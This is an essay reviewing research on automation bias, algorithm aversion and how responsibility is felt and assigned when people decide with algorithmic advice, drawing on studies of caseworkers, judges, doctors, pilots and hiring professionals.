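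McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive a rule of this form from a more general model. They separate the harm a mistake does from the extra penalty a person suffers for making it against the algorithm's advice. This matters because a high threshold can be justified. If paying a fraudster did five times as much harm as cutting off an honest claimant, the caseworker ought to be 83% sure the algorithm is wrong before overriding it. But if each mistake does 2 units of harm and a mistaken override brings her a further 8 units of penalty, the right threshold is 50%. The penalty raises hers to 83%, so she wrongly follows the advice whenever her certainty lies between the two.

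The penalty for wrongly departing from a recommendation can come from a supervisor, but McLaughlin and Spiess show that it can also result from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Someone who treats the recommended action as her reference point will feel worse about a mistake she made by departing from it than about one she made by following it.

Their simplest example shows who suffers from the distortion. A person and an algorithm each see a different piece of evidence, represented by a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The case is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1, and the algorithm recommends caution when its own number is above one half. In the benefits office, this would make half of all claims fraudulent, which is far too many but keeps the arithmetic simple. With equal harm from both mistakes, the results are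 as follows:

| The caseworker has | Honest claimants cut off, per 100 claims | Fraudulent claims paid, per 100 claims | All mistakes, per 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own evidence | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| A recommendation, with no extra penalty | 6.3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| A recommendation, with a penalty of 8 for wrongly paying against it | 11.8 | 3.5 | 15.3 |

The recommendation still reduces mistakes overall, but the penalty cancels nearly all of the benefit to honest claimants. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings a recommendation can make decisions worse than they would be without one.

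The blame calculation leaves out conscience. A caseworker who would feel guilty about leaving a family without money may override the software when she is only 60% sure it is wrong. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally likely to come to light, but an audit may expose a payment to a fraudster, while an honest claimant who is wrongly refused may never appeal. Finally, it assumes that she already knows *p*, although she has to read the file to estimate it. If an ordinary file could never make her 83% sure, reading it would not change her decision, and she would have no selfish reason to open it. Fear of blame can therefore stop her checking even if the software makes many mistakes.

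### Does overriding really bring more blame?

Albright's study of Kentucky bail decisions suggests that judges act as if an algorithm's recommendation makes them less answerable for a decision. Judges there could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. From June 2011, when the predicted risk was low or moderate, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant must post to leave jail. The method of prediction stayed the same, so if algorithms influence judges only by informing them, the recommendation should have made no difference.

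Lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50%. Part of the rise may have come from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had been using in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, she attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Her explanation is that a judge who releases someone on a recommendation can expect to share the blame if the release goes wrong. The results fit this explanation, but they do not establish what the judges feared, and some may have read the recommendation as the new policy.

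The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms based on risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

Researchers have also tested the premise directly. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a doctor who consulted an AI system and then chose a chemotherapy dose that harmed a cancer patient. American adults rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted the advice averaged 5.45 and doctors who rejected it averaged 4.74. When it had recommended a non-standard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers found statistically equivalent. German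 physicians showed a similar pattern. Following the system therefore protected doctors most clearly when its advice matched standard practice. The gap is also small compared with the caseworker's ratio of five to one, although a rating of reasonableness is not a measure of blame.

Ozer and colleagues found no such protection for judges. In their survey experiments, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In the first study, respondents blamed the judge about 9% more if he had agreed with an algorithm, and about 6% more if he had gone against it, than if he had decided alone. Both effects were small, and neither appeared in a later sample. Respondents blamed the judge more if they thought he had let the algorithm's judgement replace his own. If voters generally react like this, a judge who cares only about public blame should use a threshold close to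 50%.

Decision-makers act on the blame they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI recommendation in psychiatry. One of them also thought that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would be at fault if the patient died. A doctor with both fears can't escape blame by following the system, and would do better to keep a record of her own reasons.

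### Why people also reject algorithms

People often refuse algorithmic help that would improve their decisions. In experiments that Chugunova and Sele review, participants predicted how successful business school graduates would be, or how many passengers airlines would carry. They could use their own forecasts or an algorithm's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to choose their own, even though the algorithm was more accurate. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

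One explanation is that people forgive a human adviser's mistakes more readily than a machine's. In a later experiment, participants had no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice they lost trust in the algorithm faster than in the person. This cannot explain every case, since patients in other studies resisted a medical AI even when they knew it was more accurate than a doctor. They worried it would overlook what was unusual about them. People also object to algorithms in moral decisions. When participants chose whether a person or an algorithm would perform a calculation that determined a third person's earnings, most preferred the person, and some punished others for choosing the algorithm.

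Other experiments found the opposite, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. Participants estimating a stranger's weight or predicting a song's popularity relied more on an algorithm's advice than on other people's. The results depend partly on whether the algorithm is compared with the participant's own judgement or with someone else's. People may be overconfident in their own ability, but they have less reason to overrate a stranger's. Experts are also more likely than laypeople to discard an algorithm's advice.

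Chugunova and Sele suggest that who has the final say explains much of the conflict. People dislike handing a decision to a machine, but they welcome its advice, and often rely on it too much, when they keep the authority to decide. In one study, aversion to a medical AI vanished when the researchers presented it as support for a doctor instead of a replacement. In another, people became more willing to use a forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chugunova and Sele call this a hypothesis that rests on relatively few studies, and their review predates the everyday use of chatbots.

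People are most likely to over-rely on a system when they keep the final say, have not noticed it making mistakes, see the task as analytical, and are busy. They are more likely to reject it when they have to give up the decision, have just seen it fail, trust their own expertise, or think the case calls for moral judgement or attention to an individual. The same person can do both, depending on the case.

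People who reject advice do not always have a good reason. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who often overrode an algorithm in bail cases, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

People seem most comfortable with decision support, in which software makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. A caseworker might object to letting the software stop payments by itself, yet follow its score on every file, confident that she could have decided otherwise.

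## How often do people follow wrong advice from decision support systems?

People follow wrong advice between about 5% and 75% of the time, depending on who they are and what else they can see. The most recent evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, in which doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis when half of ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate language models critically.

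These figures measure only reliance, the first of the three steps in the substitution effect. The researchers recorded what people decided but rarely asked them to defend their decisions.

### Pilots and the wrong engine

The best-known early result comes from a flight simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which compared crews using a paper checklist during an engine shutdown with crews using one of two electronic versions. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a paper checklist.

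A quarter of the pilots would therefore probably have shut down the wrong engine even without the automated checklist, which accounts for the other 50 percentage points. Mosier and colleagues thought the danger came from checklists that display the state of the aircraft, because crews can read them instead of the instruments. They also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who worked from memory, and concluded that relying on memory discourages people from gathering information too, so the problem is not limited to computers.

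This is a clear case of automation bias, because the pilots had the contrary evidence in front of them. But we can't tell from the percentages whether a pilot would have blamed the checklist afterwards or admitted that he should have looked at the instruments.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

A language model can give reasons for its advice in fluent prose, whereas the automated checklist only gave an instruction. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the 2025 trial, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half of the doctors received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know each doctor's group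 marked the answers.

Doctors who saw the unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those who saw the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

The averages probably understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because only three of the six cases contained errors and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. However, a lower mark does not prove that a doctor copied an error, because the reviewers also marked the evidence and the next steps that each doctor proposed.

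*Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, mentions diffusion of responsibility as one possible reason doctors might accept bad advice. The trial could not test this because it measured only diagnostic scores. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, but every doctor received the flawed suggestions because the researchers were testing a remedy for automation bias.

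Radiologists were much less accurate when they received wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

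That product was fictional, and the researchers set its error rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without the help of a working model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about 2%. In 12 of those, a pathologist did harm by adopting the wrong prediction.

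Those 12 readings are 0.2% of the total, but 10% of the readings in which the model was wrong. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model may care most about the 0.2%, but the 10% is the figure needed to judge whether pathologists check the model. Even 10% is far below what the radiologists' results suggest, although it covers only readings that became less accurate with the model's help. It excludes cases in which agreeing with a wrong prediction did no additional harm because the pathologist would have misread the specimen anyway.

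### Good advice and bad advice together

A fair assessment has to count both how often doctors follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, because a doctor who ignored every suggestion would never make the first mistake. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) counted both among 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers.

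CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones. To judge how well they distinguished good advice from bad, Chanda and colleagues looked only at decisions in which the advice could have made a difference:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | What the physicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
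| Wrong | Correct | 171 | Adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 48 | Kept their own answer in 64.6% |

These physicians were selective about following CORA, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where it was wrong. If they had followed it blindly, they would have scored near 100% in the first row and near zero in the second.

The citations seem to have strongly affected whether physicians followed CORA's wrong answers. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support in the sources, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing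 may have read its sources more generously, although the researchers told physicians to judge the two separately.

These physicians also come closer to being accountable than the pilots did. A physician who changes her answer because a cited guideline seems to support the advice has a mistaken reason, but one that a patient could challenge.

Explanations can mislead in the same way. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, assessed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among laypeople, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when the tool was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave a convincing explanation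 for bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an algorithm?

None of these medical studies shows that people defer to software more than they would to a person. The doctors in Pakistan might have done just as badly with wrong suggestions from a senior colleague. To find out, researchers have to give people the same advice and vary only its source.

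Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined they sat on the board of a secondary school that had three new teachers and could keep two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

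The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and often had the best. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted participants as following the score if they chose to let that teacher go.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

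Among citizens, the differences were small enough to be chance. The civil servants followed advice from the algorithm significantly less often than advice from the consultants, but they took part the month after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag applicants, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller and not significant.

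The comparison isolates the effect of the word "algorithm", which experiments that compare algorithmic advice with no advice cannot do. In this task, the word had little or no effect. With both groups of citizens combined, the experiments could reliably detect a difference of about five points, so they may have missed a smaller one.

However, equal deference to both sources does not show that people judge for themselves, because the comparison would also have shown no difference if 80% of participants had followed the score whatever its source. The low rates are separate evidence, but they are hard to interpret. No group decided without a score, so we can't tell how many participants would have dismissed the same teacher on the written evaluation alone. The score was also not known to be wrong, and someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a decent reason to follow it.

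Comparing algorithms with human experts matters less for accountability than for automation bias. A board member who tells a dismissed teacher "the consultants scored you lowest" explains no more than one who says "the algorithm scored you lowest." The experiments did not ask participants to justify their choice to the teacher, so they cannot show how many would have answered this way.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also suspected that people are more likely to follow advice that agrees with a stereotype. In the second experiment, participants followed the score 12.3% of the time when the lowest-scoring teacher had a common Moroccan-Dutch surname, and 8.6% of the time when she had a typical Dutch one. This is weak evidence because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The civil servants were instead less likely to dismiss the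 teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

A second experiment on the source of advice had a different result. Sele and Chugunova describe it in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. It took place in autumn 2021 with 292 students at the technical university ETH, who used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers chose estimates that were almost identical and told the students that the two sources were equally accurate on average.

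When the students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 points. Putting a human in the loop thus made people more willing to use the algorithm, but on average the students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often than those with small errors, and tended to change them less when they did. They also adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones.

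Sele and Chugunova are right that the students failed as an emergency brake, but the students had little information that could reveal a bad estimate. A Dutch board member could see a glowing evaluation next to a poor score, while a student with a brief profile had no obvious sign that an estimate was 30 places too high. This may also explain why the source of the advice mattered to the students. Without contrary evidence, people have to decide how far to trust the adviser, and the students appear to have trusted the model more.

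### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Participants in all of these experiments knew they were taking part in research. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had produced wrong scores. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

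The fault fed wrong inputs to the model, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after staff began using the software.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory in error. If they had followed the label blindly, the two figures would have been the same.

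Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The results tended to support their decisions, as the county provided services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high made little difference to what staff did, except at the very top of the scale.

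Staff would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases if they had ignored the software, because the calls themselves would have alarmed them. But their decisions changed after the software arrived. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, but they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. They evidently used the score and departed from it when other information in the case contradicted it.

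The 57% figure is not an error rate, because a case that narrowly missed the mandatory label could still deserve an investigation, and the recalculated score is itself only a prediction. Most of the errors were also mild. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions, so they can only suggest that staff did well because they heard the call, had access to the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The researchers wonder whether people who join later will do as well.

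The study gives encouraging evidence about workers' judgement and indirect evidence about accountability. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case, so they presumably had a reason to give, but they did not need approval to follow the label.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Advice can also be wrong because it is unfair. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

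The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well at the sums or repaid a lot. A third of the professionals decided without advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI, which used neither. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

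Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched the advice about half the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, since most would have earned more by always following either AI's advice.

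The biased advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. Even a weak influence can do this if it always pushes in the same direction, because its effects add up over many choices. The 477 people who used the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices. An agency that looked only at how often its staff disagreed with the software would find frequent disagreement and could miss the discrimination.

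The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at about 91% compared with 84.5%. The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards and found that they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Somebody who says "I chose him because the company wants the best performer" has given her own reason for the choice, even if a rejected woman has every right to object to it.

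### Why the results differ

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats deference as dependent on conditions and argues that it is not an inevitable result of exposure to AI. The studies above support this, but they differ in too many ways for a comparison of any two to isolate a single cause.

Whether people follow wrong advice probably depends most on whether they have independent evidence. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation beside the score, the hotline staff had the call and the records, and the ETH students had almost nothing. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. People also have to notice the evidence. The Dutch participants could hardly miss an evaluation in the same table as the score, but the pilots had to look at their instruments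 during an emergency to see the contradiction with the checklist. The form of the advice may have made this worse, since Jovchevski and colleagues cite research showing that automation bias increases when a system recommends a specific action instead of only helping with the analysis.

More time lets people use the evidence but does not ensure that they will. The hotline staff had time to inspect the records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, about three times the caseworker's four-minute limit, but the planted errors still misled them.

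High stakes might make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of child abuse. Consistent with this, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in a real clinical setting that specialists copied a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were practically indistinguishable from those of specialists who had not seen the assessments. But the trial included no planted errors, so it does not show how specialists would have responded to bad advice. High stakes can also increase the fear of blame, which may make following the system more attractive. None of these studies varied the stakes while keeping the task the same.

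Experience usually protects people, but not completely. Very experienced radiologists lost less accuracy than beginners, and in Xu's study medical students deferred to wrong advice more than practising physicians did. Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as part of the evidence. Experience with a reliable machine can have the opposite effect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not reported.

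In Xu's study, both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI's advice when they saw it before forming their own view. The average benefit of AI may depend less on the order. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Seeing the advice first is dangerous in the minority of cases where the advice is wrong.

People can follow wrong advice even after making their own judgement. All of the physicians in the CORA study judged first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. But each had recorded their judgement, so a colleague could ask why they gave it up. The caseworker sees the score before she opens the file and may never have formed a judgement of her own.

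## Do people who decide with an algorithm feel, carry and receive less responsibility?

The better an algorithm is, the less the person using it usually contributes to the outcome, and people in experiments notice this. They also seem to feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine than when they decide alone, but sharing it with another person has a similar effect. It is unclear whether other people blame them less.

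Influence, feeling and blame can vary independently, so each needs its own measure.

### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring the causal responsibility of the person who formally decides by how well the final outcome could be predicted from the system's output alone. The less the output helps predict the outcome, the more responsibility the person has. This ranges from none, when the output always predicts the outcome, to full responsibility, when it doesn't help predict it at all.

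Their measure uses entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome *Z* can take several values, each with a probability *p*, its entropy is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where Σ means that the terms for all the possible values are added up. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has none.

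Conditional entropy, written *H*(*Z* | *Y*), is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once we know the system's output *Y*. Douer and Meyer define the person's responsibility as the share of the original uncertainty that remains:

Responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Suppose the software recommends stopping half of all claims and paying the other half, and the caseworker overrides the same proportion of both groups. Half of the claims still end in a stopped payment, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit and the responsibility figure equals the conditional entropy. This depends only on her override rate, *r*:

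*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂ (1 − *r*)

If she overrides 0.58% of recommendations, as staff did with a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, the two terms are about 0.043 and 0.008, and her figure is their sum, about 0.05. If she overrides 20%, the terms are about 0.46 and 0.26, and her figure is about 0.72.

| Override rate | Responsibility figure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
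| 0.58% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

A figure of 0.05 does not mean that she decided 5% of the claims. The figure rises quickly with the first few overrides because a rare override is very surprising to someone who knows only the recommendation. It falls back to 0 for a caseworker who always does the opposite of the recommendation, because her decisions are then perfectly predictable.

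The figure measures influence but not quality. The caseworker who overrides the score on a whim in one case out of five would get 0.72, as would a colleague who overrides it just as often after reading every file.

A low figure doesn't prove that someone is deferring, either. A caseworker who never looks at the software's score can still have one. If half of all claims are fraudulent, she and the software each judge 90% of them correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18% of claims and her figure will be 0.68. If both were right 99% of the time, they would disagree on about 2% and her figure would be 0.14. She would still be judging every claim herself, but her judgement would seldom change the outcome. Douer and Meyer accordingly describe their measure as the person's *unique* contribution. An agency with a very low override rate would still have to find out whether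 its staff read the files.

The measure is also an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer contrast it with a measure that other researchers use for single decisions, which sets a person's responsibility at 1/(*N* + 1). *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would have made the person's action decisive. When the caseworker stopped the claimant's payment, her action was already decisive, because he would have been paid if she had overridden the score. So *N* is 0 and her responsibility for that decision is 1, even if her average for the year is 0.05. The average is a poor excuse to give the claimant, who is asking about his own payment.

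Douer and Meyer developed their measure with autonomous weapons in mind, since governments often promise to keep a human in the loop when a machine can kill. They calculated that the person's share of responsibility is often low even when she has the final say. Their original model assumes that conditions are stable and that the person knows how accurate the system is and uses it rationally, so they then tested it on people.

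### Do people know how much they contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. A rectangle appeared on a screen, and the student had to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective rectangles tended to be longer, but the lengths of intact and defective ones overlapped. A red or green light showed an automated system's conclusion.

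The researchers gave half of the students a harder task. On their own, these students could classify about 69% of items correctly, and the others about 87%. Every student worked with two systems, one right about 69% of the time and the other about 87%. Afterwards, the students rated statements about how much they had relied on each system, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7 for felt responsibility.

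| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted share | Actual share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students contributed less when the system was better, and they felt less responsible. Across these four conditions and two more from a second experiment, the correlation between students' average actual share of the contribution and their average felt responsibility was 0.94.

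The second row departs furthest from the prediction. These students should have left nearly everything to the system, but they overrated their own ability and contributed almost four times as much as the model recommends. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Their larger share of responsibility therefore made the results worse. This is not unusual. According to *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024), research fairly consistently finds that a person with a decision aid does no better than the better of the two alone.

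In the second experiment, 30 students who could manage only 69% used two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One matched the students' priorities. The other was tuned so strongly against missing defects that it flagged 99.6% of defective items and also 65% of intact ones. The students' actual share of responsibility was 43% with the first system and 85% with the second, and their felt responsibility was 2.3 and 4.2. A system with different priorities from its user's can thus leave her with more of the decision, even when it is much better at the task than she is. A caseworker who realises that the supplier tuned the fraud score to recover as much money as possible has a similar reason to depart from it.

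How good students thought the system was explained more of their responsibility ratings than their actual contribution did, so they do not seem to have judged their responsibility mainly by observing their own actions. If this holds in workplaces, an agency that exaggerates its software's accuracy could make staff feel less responsible even if they decide exactly as before.

"Felt responsibility" is too strong a name for what these ratings measured, because the statements were about reliance, such as whether the student could have performed as well without the system. A student could truthfully say that she relied heavily on the light and still blame herself for each wrong rejection.

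### Sharing a decision with a machine

Ryad Titah, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, borrows from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea of a *sense* of responsibility, which is closer to conscience. It involves thinking critically about the purpose of one's actions and their possible consequences for oneself and others. Titah thinks companies' responsible AI efforts neglect it because they concentrate on legal and reputational risk.

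Two of his studies examined what leads drivers to take back control of a self-driving car. In the first, the more people trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for operating the vehicle, but their sense of agency, or feeling of control, did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

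Titah infers that a sizable proportion of users may feel encouraged to avoid the responsibility to intervene. The result also supports the conclusion that people can accept responsibility in general without it affecting what they plan to do. A caseworker might sincerely agree that she decides every claim and still not open the files. But the study measured drivers' intentions by questionnaire, and drivers may act differently on a motorway.

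It also does not compare machines with people. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people feel less responsible when others who could also act are present. To find out whether a machine affects people's sense of responsibility differently than a person does, researchers need to compare it with a human partner.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, made this comparison in an experiment with 399 people in Jena, most of them students. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the recipient has no say. A player who decided alone could take 6 units and leave the recipient 1, or give them both 5. Other groups had two deciders, who each got 6 if both chose the unequal split. If either chose the equal split, everyone got 5.

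In some of these groups, both deciders were human. In the rest, a computer chose on behalf of the second player, who still received the money. The computer chose each option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and the participants knew this. After choosing, but before learning the outcome, they rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100, along with how guilty they would feel if the unequal split went ahead.

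People who decided alone rated their responsibility 14 points higher than those who shared the decision with another person. Those who shared it with a computer rated their responsibility only 2.4 points lower than those who shared it with a person (95% confidence interval from about 9 points lower to 4 points higher). Guilt did not differ significantly between any of the conditions compared.

Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected people to feel *more* responsible when deciding with a computer, because it cannot take a share of the blame. They found this on only one question, where participants felt about 19 points more responsible for the other decider's earnings when a computer had made that person's choice. That makes sense, because that person could no longer protect their own interests.

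People chose selfishly most often with a human partner and least often when deciding alone, but these differences could have been due to chance. With only about 60 active deciders in each condition, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In an earlier experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, sharing the decision with another person raised the proportion of selfish choices from 26% to 65%.

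The abstract of *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), an earlier conference version of the 2018 paper, reports "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". It does not specify which conditions differed, so it is not evidence that machines in particular weaken responsibility. The full paper found a strong effect of sharing, but no clear effect of sharing with a computer instead of a person.

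The computer in Jena made decisions alongside people, whereas the caseworker's software gave advice. Its rule was also simple and transparent. Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately left out the unpredictability of complex software, which might give people a better excuse.

### Do other people blame them less?

A decision-maker's own feelings may matter less to her than what a supervisor, a court or the public thinks. Lay judgements also affect the law, because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out.

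In an MIT study, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), participants considered decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. They held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed. The reduction was about the same as when a human adviser had contributed, even though participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. This resembles the result from Jena in that responsibility falls when another person or a machine takes part, and the two appear to reduce it by similar amounts.

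Advice from an ordinary instrument may not have this effect. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools study reveals paradoxical views on AI assistants* (2023) describes two online studies, with 746 and 194 participants, by Louis Longin and colleagues in Munich. Participants read about a driver with various kinds of assistant and allocated responsibility for what happened. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, they divided responsibility between the driver and an AI assistant, but not between the driver and an instrument without AI, even though they regarded the AI as a tool and the driver made the final decision. If the public treats a fraud score in the same way, people may hold a caseworker less responsible when she says "the system flagged it" than when she says "the form had a box ticked", although she could have overruled either.

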